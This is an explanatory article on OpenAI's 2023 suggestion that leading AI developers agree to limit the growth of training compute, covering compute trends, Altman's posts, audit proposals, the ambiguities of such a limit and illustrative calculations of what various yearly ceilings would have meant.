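# OpenAI's 2023 proposals for agreed limits on the growth of frontier AI

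## OpenAI, compute and the race to build larger models before February 2023

OpenAI is the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. It aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined in 2023 as AI systems generally smarter than humans, and to see that everyone benefits from it. In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the computing power used for new models grows. In May Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* an agreed yearly limit on the growth of AI capability instead.

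### Training runs and why they grew

The AI models OpenAI builds are very large sets of adjustable numbers. In a training run, computers feed the model examples (text, images, positions in a game), measure how far off its output is, and adjust the numbers slightly to improve the next output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

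The number of operations used to train a model is easy to calculate when its developer publishes enough detail. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) does this for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images, each seen 90 times. Producing an output for one image took about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, each counted as two operations, and adjusting the model's parameters afterwards brought the total to about three times that amount. The product is roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI checked this figure against the hardware and training time. Two graphics chips running for five to six days at about a third of their peak speed would perform nearly the same number of operations.

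Developers kept enlarging their training runs because larger runs kept producing better models. *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report by Lohn and Musser that borrowed OpenAI's title, traces this practice to image classification, where researchers found early on that more computing power reliably improved results. The report was published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Once image systems had passed human level on some tasks, the field moved on to games such as Go and then to language, and the runs kept growing. The industry uses "the frontier" to mean the most capable models of the day and the people who build them. Training compute is a fair guide to who is at the frontier, since the models that use the most compute are the most likely to advance it, according to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022).

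Compute is only a rough guide to AI progress. In 2018 OpenAI named three drivers of progress (better algorithms, data and compute) and chose to study compute largely because it is the easiest to measure. The appendix to its study lists important results that needed very little compute. Training the model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, took about 0.09 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is roughly 10²⁰ operations. A translation system among the large runs on OpenAI's chart took 79 petaflop/s-days, almost 900 times as much.

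Most of the growth in compute came from higher spending. OpenAI attributed the trend mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them, with faster chips as a smaller cause. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending. Because the growth depends largely on how much compute companies decide to buy, they could, at least in principle, agree to slow it.

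### "AI and compute" and its later readings

OpenAI published *AI and compute* on 16 May 2018. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) attributes the post to Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated the training compute of well-known systems and found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is growth of about 11.5 times a year (2^(12/3.4)), which the post rounds to "roughly a factor of 10". Training compute rose by a factor of 300,000 between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. It would have risen about sevenfold if it had doubled every two years, the pace the post gives for Moore's law.

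Amodei and Hernandez claimed that their estimate for each system was accurate only to within a factor of two or three, but that error is small next to a 300,000-fold rise. The sample is a greater weakness, because it has only about 15 systems and one or two unusual projects near the end can change the whole trend. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, and concluded that work on safety and on malicious use had to start at once. In a later addendum, OpenAI also asked policymakers to consider more funding for academic research, but it did not suggest that anyone should slow the trend.

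Outside researchers doubted early on that such growth could last. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that the figures could suggest very capable AI was further away, although many people had taken them as a sign that it was closer. If compute had grown much faster than anyone realised, then the progress people had already seen had taken more compute than they assumed, and each unit of compute had produced less progress. He compared AI to drug research, where spending has climbed steeply but the flow of new drugs has not, and expected AI progress to slow when the money ran short, in which case no agreement would be needed to bring about a slowdown.

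By 2021 the original trend no longer held. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, added later experiments to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled less than once in three years, while the old rate implied around ten doublings. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, used only about 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero.

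Sevilla and colleagues then offered a way to reconcile the two findings. They gathered 123 milestone systems, several times more than any earlier study, and concluded that OpenAI had treated two separate trends as one. The compute used to train ordinary models had doubled about every six months since 2010. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a few rich companies had trained models 10 to 100 times larger, and the compute used for these larger models had since grown more slowly.

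| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year (computed from the doubling time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, largest runs | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 11.5 times |
| Lyzhov, largest runs | 2018–2020 | more than 2 years | less than 1.4 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | about 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | about 2.3 times |

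The large-scale row, which covers the frontier, is the less certain of Sevilla and colleagues' two. It rests on 16 models, and the plausible range for the doubling time is roughly 8 to 17 months. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical test. So in early 2023 a reader looking for the normal yearly growth of the biggest training runs could find credible estimates from about twofold to more than tenfold, and "limit the rate of growth" would have meant something quite different under each.

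### What Altman and OpenAI had said about regulation and racing

Altman was writing about rules for AI development before OpenAI existed. In early 2015, as president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, he published a two-part blog post on what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he described its development as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in *Machine intelligence, part 2* he discussed what governments should do about it. The press seems to have noticed, since Dataconomy ran an article headlined *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

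Altman wanted the United States to regulate the development of such systems through a new agency, and wanted every other government to regulate it too. Regulators would look for groups anywhere in the world that seemed to be training a significant machine intelligence. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without revealing how they had built them. Stricter rules would apply past a certain "checkpoint". His examples were working on computers cut off from any network, having outsiders review parts of the code, and requiring a human decision before each new round of software that improves itself. The first superhuman system would have to operate under built-in rules against harming humanity. Groups that complied would get generous research funding. He thought the rules would work through funding, since venture firms and large technology companies do not want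 to break major laws.

He said the proposals were not nearly specific enough, and he doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidents, because people would always be the weak link. He also wanted rules that slowed innovation as little as possible.

The checkpoint is a fixed threshold, so a company would have the same duties there whether it arrived in one year or in ten. Requiring a human decision before each round of self-improvement comes closer to a speed limit, since software could improve no faster than people approved each step. Altman proposed no limit on compute or its growth, and he mentioned computing power only in a footnote, as a way of guessing when machines might match the brain. Among those he thanked for reading drafts was Dario Amodei ("especially Dario"), who co-wrote *AI and compute* three years later.

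OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in the same year as *AI and compute*. The Charter defines AGI a little differently from the 2023 post, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In its best-known clause, OpenAI wrote that it worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming a competitive race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but typically OpenAI would step in once the rival was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

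This is a striking promise for a company to make, but a narrow one. It bound only OpenAI, and only if somebody else was ahead. The Charter names no one to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious or whether its chance of success has passed one half. OpenAI also gave itself a reason to stay ahead, writing in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective and that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. In the February 2023 post, Altman cited the clause as evidence that OpenAI's structure gave it the right incentives. The clause was still in the Charter in August 2026, although Altman's *Our principles* (2026) did not repeat it.

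### Early 2023 and the case for a gradual approach

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the reaction surprised even OpenAI. When the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman in January 2023 why ChatGPT had surprised people so much, he said he did not know, according to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. He added that the underlying model had already been available in OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside programmers use its systems. Bove (2023) reported in *Fortune* that same month that Altman described the bad outcome for AI as "lights-out for all of us." In February Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put a chatbot into its search engine Bing. GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model, followed in March. Epoch AI dates the start of the AI boom to ChatGPT's launch and notes that the chipmaker Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023.

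When Altman wrote about limiting growth, OpenAI was at the front of the race and had just made it faster. He saw no contradiction, because he thought that releasing models early was itself a safety measure. In the February post he argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one, because it gives people and governments time to see what the systems do, adapt the economy, write rules, and make their mistakes while the stakes are still fairly low. A developer that deploys weaker systems and learns from them is also less likely to have only one chance to get things right. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. Altman later traced the strategy to the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2, an earlier language model, though in hindsight he thought the worry was misplaced.

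He added that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if releases began to do more harm than good, for instance by helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. He did not say how anyone would recognise that point.

The same preference for gradual change applies to what happens after AGI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years, which gives developers time to find the faults in one generation of systems before the next arrives. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and may leave no time to correct anything. Altman called AI that can speed up science a special case that might matter more than everything else, because a system that can speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. He thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that AGI developers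 would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, if only to give society time to adapt.

As first published, the post also said that the safest combination was for AGI to come soon and for takeoff then to be slow. Part of the reasoning concerns compute overhang, a stock of computing power well beyond what developers are using at the time. If AGI arrives after years of chip-building, somebody can suddenly run it at a vastly larger scale, which isn't possible while chips are still scarce. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* develops the argument and adds that a moratorium on large training runs would itself enlarge the overhang, because chips would go on improving while nobody used them for bigger models. The essay also concedes that other gains in safety might outweigh those of a slow takeoff. More years of research before AGI could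 be one such gain, so the case for reaching AGI soon depends on how much those years are worth.

In February Altman wrote that society could not stop AGI development forever and, given the benefits, should not want to. In May he, Brockman and Sutskever made the same case about superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than AGI. They argued that it was getting cheaper to build every year and that more developers were building it, so stopping it would take something like a worldwide surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

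## February 2023: the sentence on limiting compute growth

Sam Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February 2023, according to an online bibliography. Most of the post is about broad principles. Only one paragraph, four sentences long and near the end of the "short term" part, deals with outside checks on AI developers.

In the first sentence Altman wrote that "efforts like ours" should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promised more detail "later this year". In the second he wrote that "at some point, it may be important" for developers to get independent review of future systems before training begins, and for "the most advanced efforts" to reach an agreement that would "limit the rate of growth" of the compute they use to create new models. In the third he asked for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model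 safe to release, or withdraw a model already in use. In the fourth he wrote that governments should have insight into training runs "above a certain scale".

| Measure | Who would act | When it would apply | How Altman put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | "efforts like ours" | before a release | important now, details to follow in 2023 |
| Independent review | he names nobody | before training starts | may be important, at some point |
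| Limit on compute growth | "the most advanced efforts", by agreement | from one model or period to the next | may be important, at some point |
| Public standards | an "AGI effort" would follow them; he names nobody to write them | during training, at release and afterwards | important now |
| Insight for governments | major world governments | runs above a size he does not give | important now |

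OpenAI could do much of this by itself. It could hire an auditor, invite a reviewer, write its own rules for stopping a run, and tell a government about its largest runs. It could also slow its own compute growth, but competitors would then overtake it, which is presumably why Altman wrote of an agreement. The growth limit got little of the early attention. For example, the headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training* (2023) came from the fourth sentence.

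### Audit before release, review before training

An auditor and a reviewer would work at different times and examine different things. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defined auditing as a structured check of whether an organisation's present or past behaviour fits the relevant principles, regulations or norms. Two of the five lead authors worked at OpenAI, so the definition is a reasonable guide to what people there meant by the word. Before a release, an auditor has a finished model and a record of how the developer made it, and can check how the developer tested the model, where the data came from, and whether public claims about the model are true.

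Before training, a reviewer has only a plan to assess, covering the size of the run, the data, the safeguards, and what the developer will do if something goes wrong halfway. The plan is hard to judge because, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, acknowledges, nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. The treaty describes restricting training by the finished system's capabilities as preferable, but limits the number of operations instead. Still, a reviewer who objects before training can prevent the run altogether. An auditor who finds a danger just before release can keep the model from customers, but by then the model exists and the company has paid for it.

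Altman called both checks "independent" and did not say who would qualify. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) separates external auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists or non-profits, whom it does not. OpenAI could have described either kind as independent. Brundage and colleagues listed four forms auditing might take, ranging from a body with government-backed power to punish to an internal audit with some of the results published, which would hardly count as independent. They also warned that nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems and that the audits would need funding.

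An audit also needs a standard to judge the developer's conduct against. Altman's third sentence is useful here because, if public standards existed for deciding that a model is safe to release, an auditor could check whether a developer had met them.

### What Altman left undefined about the growth limit

Altman described an agreement among the most advanced developers to limit growth in the compute they use to create new models. He did not mention a law, treaty or regulator.

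It helps to write his idea as a rule. Let C be the compute that a developer uses for new models in one period, and let g be the largest growth factor the agreement permits. Then:

C (next period) ≤ g × C (this period)

To apply the rule, somebody has to choose g, the length of the period, the starting value of C and exactly which computation C includes. Altman described the last of these only loosely. He also did not say when the rule would start, who would check it, what would happen to a developer that broke it, or how new developers would join.

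He did not write "annual" or "per year" either. The yearly limit comes from OpenAI's May 2023 post, where it applies to capability. A reader of the February post could just as well measure growth from one model to the next. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI has historically raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, except GPT-5. A limit of 100-fold per generation would therefore have required no change from OpenAI. It would also have allowed compute to grow at any speed in calendar time, because a company can release generations more often and decides which models count as a new generation.

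The choice of baseline decides who gains from the agreement. If each developer starts from its own past compute, a company with ten times a rival's compute stays ten times ahead for as long as both grow at the permitted rate, and a newcomer with no earlier model has a baseline of zero and is never allowed to train anything. If everyone shares one ceiling that starts from the largest existing model, a newcomer can go straight to the frontier, and the limit binds only the leader. Either way, a developer that knows the starting date has a reason to train an unusually large model just before it.

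Which companies count as "the most advanced efforts" also changes over time. A company outside the group could increase its compute as fast as it liked until it caught up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing frontier AI, cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers halted completely. Catching up would take longer if the leaders only slowed down, but an agreement that never admitted the followers would still stop working eventually.

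Altman gave no date or condition for the limit beyond "at some point". The blogger Scott Alexander objected to such indefinite timing in his post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). OpenAI's earlier Charter was more precise, since it at least gives a typical condition for helping a rival.

The fourth sentence of the paragraph comes closest to providing a verifier. A government that knew about every large training run could compare this year's runs with last year's, although Altman did not make this connection and insight into the runs would not itself give a government the power to act. In a footnote, Altman considered it lucky that AGI will apparently need huge amounts of compute, "and thus the world will know who is working on it". That would help identify the parties to an agreement, but checking the growth in their compute would require two comparable measurements from each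 developer. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues had recommended that at least one AI lab measure the compute of a single project in great detail and report whether others could adopt the method, partly because claims about compute were hard to compare.

Companies can face penalties for breaking an agreement even without a treaty. Brundage and colleagues give the example of ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body. Companies that hold patents essential to its standards must license them on fair terms, and a company that refuses may face a claim for breach of contract. Brundage and colleagues also warn that AI companies drafting an agreement may face antitrust problems if they share unpublished strategic or research plans with competitors. A growth limit would probably require some such sharing, since each developer would have to tell somebody how large its next models will be.

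Later proposals have supplied such missing details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold chosen to be slightly below the compute of recent near-frontier models such as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴) and high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. By the paper's estimate, between 50 and 100 existing models had used more as of mid-2025. Staff of a monitoring body could see the training data of supervised runs, under rules that protect trade secrets and personal information. This fixed threshold is far stricter than anything Altman suggested, but it would let a company know whether its next run was legal.

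Gan sets out six rules for pacing a developer and describes what a regulator would have to observe for each one. If a rule makes AI researchers use an older model, the regulator must know which model they are using. If a rule reserves a minimum share of compute for customers and for safety research, the regulator must know how the company classifies its compute. The regulator would also need to know this to enforce a limit on the growth of compute "used for creating new models".

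### Which compute counts

The narrowest reading counts only the training run that produces the model a company releases. OpenAI's 2018 study supports this reading, because it measured growth by the compute in the largest training runs. The chart's caption, which AI Impacts reproduces, refers to the compute "used to train selected results". But "creating" is a broader word than "training", which Altman used elsewhere in the same paragraph. Although the difference may mean nothing in a blog post, it would matter a great deal in an agreement, because companies use most of their research compute on work other than the training runs for released models.

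*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. About $500 million of that went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of this kind of spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Their share of the computing operations is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

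A middle reading counts every training run, including the trial runs before a final one, which Epoch AI notes are often called "derisking runs". The widest reading also counts other experiments and synthetic data generation. Under all of these readings, the limit excludes compute used to serve existing models to customers, although the distinction is less clear when a company uses an existing model to write training data for the next one.

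The wider reading is not always the stricter one. Suppose a developer uses 10 units of compute a year to create models, 1 on the final run and 9 on everything else, which is roughly OpenAI's proportion in 2024. Suppose also that the agreement lets C double.

- If C is the final run, that run may rise to 2 units. The other 9 units may grow to 40 or to 400.
- If C is all research and development compute, the total may rise to 20 units. The developer could cut its experiments to 5 and use 15 for the final run, which is a fifteenfold increase under a twofold limit.

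A limit on final runs controls how large the next model can be, while a limit on all research compute controls the developer's total work. An agreement could include both.

Experiments also matter because they are one source of better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) starts from the premise that capabilities rise with both more compute and more efficient algorithms, and that finding those algorithms can itself take a lot of compute. Under a limit on final training runs, a developer could use its spare chips to search for better algorithms and get a stronger model from a run of the same size. A limit on all research compute would also slow that search.

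The same paper distinguishes two meanings of "compute": the total number of operations, and hardware capacity, which is the number of operations per second that the available chips can perform. A company that trains for twice as long on the same chips doubles its operations without adding hardware. Conversely, developers need many chips to test a better way of splitting work between chips, but they don't have to train whole models. A limit on chips would therefore affect this research, while a limit on operations would barely do so.

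### What it means to limit a rate of growth

The ordinary reading of "limit the rate of growth" is a maximum percentage increase per period, so compute would keep multiplying, but by no more than the permitted factor. Altman's sentence leaves open whether that factor would match the current trend or be lower. A limit at the current trend would matter only if somebody wanted to speed up, while a lower one would require the parties to slow down from the beginning.

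A rule could also limit the amount of compute added in each period. A developer that starts with 100 units could use up to 3,200 after five years if the limit is a doubling every year, but 600 if the limit is 100 extra units every year. Both rules allow 200 units after the first year.

Growth can also refer to all the computing power that exists. In the economic model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), total installed compute follows

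K(t) = K₀ × e^(gt)

where t is time in months and g is ln 2 / 6, which means that compute doubles every six months. Developers divide this stock between serving customers, capability research and safety research. A limit on K would slow all three uses. Altman's phrase rules out this reading, since most chips that serve customers are not creating new models, but his own argument about overhang makes it relevant.

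Altman preferred AGI to come soon partly to keep that overhang small. An agreement that slowed only the creation of models while factories kept making chips would enlarge it. In Gan's model, with compute doubling every six months, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute to follow a research path that would have taken half of it a year earlier. It could use the rest for safety research or, if the agreement collapsed, to catch up quickly.

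Readers were not sure what Altman meant by overhang. In the comments on *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023), a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that if AGI came soon, developers would not yet have scaled up as far as they could, so the overhang would be large. Another thought he meant that after a ten-year delay, hardware would be so good that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. On the second view, a growth limit would make the overhang worse, at least if chips kept improving in the meantime, but this is much less clear on the first view.

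### Slowing down "at critical junctures"

Altman returned to the subject in the "long term" part of the post, where he wrote that coordination among AGI developers to slow down "at critical junctures will likely be important". It seems natural to read this passage with the one on limiting compute growth, since that limit is the only concrete method of slowing down together that he mentions in the post, but he did not connect the two himself.

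Slowing down at a critical juncture and limiting the growth of compute fit together only partly. A critical juncture is a moment, so slowing down there suggests something temporary, whereas the effect of a limit on growth accumulates over several periods. The limit would have to start well before the juncture to make much difference by then. Altman also expected the last stages of the transition to go quickly even if it began slowly, which would leave little time to negotiate near the end.

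Compute may also be the wrong quantity to limit at that stage. Altman was worried about AGI that speeds up its own progress, and *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how this would weaken a compute limit. In its model, the pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of research compute and to how productive the developer's own AI makes the research. The model assumes that this productivity rises tenfold between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A developer whose research compute did not grow would therefore be moving ten times faster by the end of that period, and getting the same speed-up from compute alone would take a hundred times as much compute. Gan's scenario makes the same assumption and takes its numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements, so the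 tenfold figure is a guess, but the direction of the effect does not depend on it.

### How firmly Altman put each point

Altman was firmest about OpenAI's general attitude, writing that the company would "operate as if these risks are existential". He was nearly as firm that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress. That could happen through faster safety research or slower capability research, and the growth limit is one of the few things in the post that would slow capabilities down.

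Audits, public standards and insight for governments come next. Altman wrote that all of them are important, in the present tense and without conditions. Slowing down at critical junctures "will likely be important", which is a fairly confident prediction. The growth limit and review before training have the weakest wording, because he wrote only that they "may" be important at some indefinite date. It is a little odd that Altman was more confident that developers would need to slow down together than about the one method he offered for doing so. He may have had other methods in mind, such as delaying releases.

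In another sentence that also begins with "At some point", Altman wrote that OpenAI would change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares writes in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023) that he had called the draft of that sentence vague, and the published version specifies plans "around continuous deployment". Altman made no such promise about the growth limit. He did not write that OpenAI would propose an agreement when the time came, sign one that somebody else proposed, or slow its own growth while others decided.

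## What a yearly limit on compute growth would have meant in numbers

Altman gave no figure for the growth limit. To see what a figure would have done, suppose, purely as an illustration, that the leading developers had agreed on a shared ceiling for the size of any training run in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The ceiling starts at GPT-4's training compute and rises by the same factor every year:

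C(t) = C₀ × g^t

Here C₀ is GPT-4's compute, g is the yearly growth factor and t is the number of years since March 2023. The ceiling doubles every ln 2 / ln g years, which is one year if g is 2 and about five months if g is 5.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the hardware and the length of the training run, but labels the estimate low-precision, so 2 × 10²⁵ is close enough for a starting point. As of September 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. It took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 25 times as much as GPT-4.

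| Yearly factor g | Doubling time | Ceiling after three years (March 2026) | When the ceiling reaches the size of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (8 times GPT-4) | late 2027 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (27 times GPT-4) | early 2026 |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (125 times GPT-4) | March 2025 |

A limit of fivefold growth per year would have changed very little, because compute was already growing at about that rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. A threefold limit would have delayed a training run the size of Grok 4's by about seven months, and a twofold limit would have delayed it by more than two years.

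### How the models since GPT-4 compare with the ceiling

The table applies the same arithmetic to other models, comparing some of Epoch AI's estimates with the ceiling in the month each model came out, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. Training finished some time before each release, when the ceiling was lower, so the comparison slightly favors the developers.

| Model (developer) | Release | Epoch AI's estimate | Ceiling if g = 2 | Ceiling if g = 3 | Ceiling if g = 5 |
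|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 17 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 16 | 44 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 46 | 7.6 | 16 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 15 | 9.0 | 22 | 65 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 50 | 10 | 26 | 85 |

On these estimates, both OpenAI models would have complied with a limit that let compute double each year, while xAI would have far exceeded it. OpenAI was not unusual in complying. The models with the most compute were often not the best ones, and Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The limit would have risen almost sixfold over that period.

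But the estimates are too rough to enforce a limit. Epoch AI inferred the figure for GPT-4.5 from its benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when researchers test it on models whose compute they know. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, puts GPT-4.5 at ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be more than two and a half times the doubling ceiling. So outside observers can't tell whether OpenAI would have kept to the limit or far exceeded it. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is even less certain, and Epoch AI marks it as speculative.

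Even the estimate for Grok 4 depends on Epoch AI's assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from Grok 3, which is better known. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip and cost $490 million. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the chips must have run at a little over half their full speed to reach 5 × 10²⁶. At a third of full speed, the total would be 3 × 10²⁶. An error of a factor of two in either model's compute would move the date in the first table by one doubling time, which is a year under the strictest limit.

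OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, may have used about as much training compute as Grok 4. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it the company's largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, but gives no number of operations. If 100,000 chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, ran for three months at 30% of full speed, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The duration and the 30% are guesses. A run of that size would have been far above the September 2026 limit if the limit had doubled each year (2.3 × 10²⁶), but below it if the limit had tripled (9.4 × 10²⁶). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online, so the next run will probably be bigger.

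### Adding algorithmic efficiency

Developers can still use compute more efficiently when it is limited. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites research which found that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, or roughly 3. Researchers multiply training compute by this gain to get effective compute.

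At the existing trend, effective compute grows by 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. If the agreement lets training compute only double, effective compute grows by 2 × 3 = 6 times a year. Progress in capability follows the logarithm of compute more closely than compute itself, because each further multiplication has tended to bring a similar step. So the ratio that matters is

ln 6 / ln 15 ≈ 0.66

Progress would slow by about a third. Training compute alone would grow 57% more slowly on the same logarithmic measure (ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43).

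The faster methods improve, the less the limit achieves. Epoch AI later estimated, with great uncertainty, that methods improve about 6-fold a year, which would cut the slowdown to about a quarter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a check for newer models that match older ones with less compute. The savings ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold.

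| Yearly gain from better methods | Growth in effective compute at the existing trend (g = 5) | Growth under a doubling limit (g = 2) | Slowdown in logarithmic terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 times | 2 times | 57% |
| 3 times | 15 times | 6 times | 34% |
| 6 times | 30 times | 12 times | 27% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 20 times | 23% |
| 60 times | 300 times | 120 times | 16% |

If training methods became 3 times as efficient each year, a developer that had never gone above GPT-4's compute could by March 2026 have trained a model as good as one that would have taken 27 times as much compute with 2023 methods. *The Closing Window* concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering fixed thresholds. Under a growth limit, g would have to fall below 1 to hold effective compute constant. With gains of 3 times a year, each year's largest run could use only a third of the previous year's compute.

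These figures assume that methods improve at the same speed with or without the limit, and researchers disagree about that. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. Half of them would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips at a time. The paper concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, although the compute needed for the more compute-intensive innovations doubles every year.

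*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), however, argues that two changes could explain most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from the older LSTM network design to the transformer, and a new balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both help more at larger scale. If so, some of the apparent gains from better methods came from more compute, and a growth limit would have slowed them too. The evidence for those years is partly extrapolated.

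*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the most explicit case that slower compute growth would greatly slow progress in AI capabilities. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, progress in methods depends on how much compute developers spend on experiments. If the growth rate of all research compute halves, the growth rate of time horizon halves too. When human researchers are added as a separate input, the drop is about 45% instead of 50%.

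In that model, the slowdown depends heavily on which compute the agreement limits. If all research compute doubles each year instead of growing fivefold, progress slows by the full 57%. If the limit covers only final training runs, compute for experiments keeps growing fivefold, and the two contribute equally to progress, the slowdown is about 28%. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that a lack of compute holds research back, which rules out AI systems that improve their own methods without more chips. Altman was worried about that kind of self-improvement, so the model is least reliable for the period he cared about most.

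### Leaders, followers and the baseline

If a shared ceiling on training compute doubles every year while a follower's runs grow fivefold, the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 2.5 a year, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up in about two and a half years. This would have brought more developers to the frontier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) finds that in a typical year since 2010, only about three notable models used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

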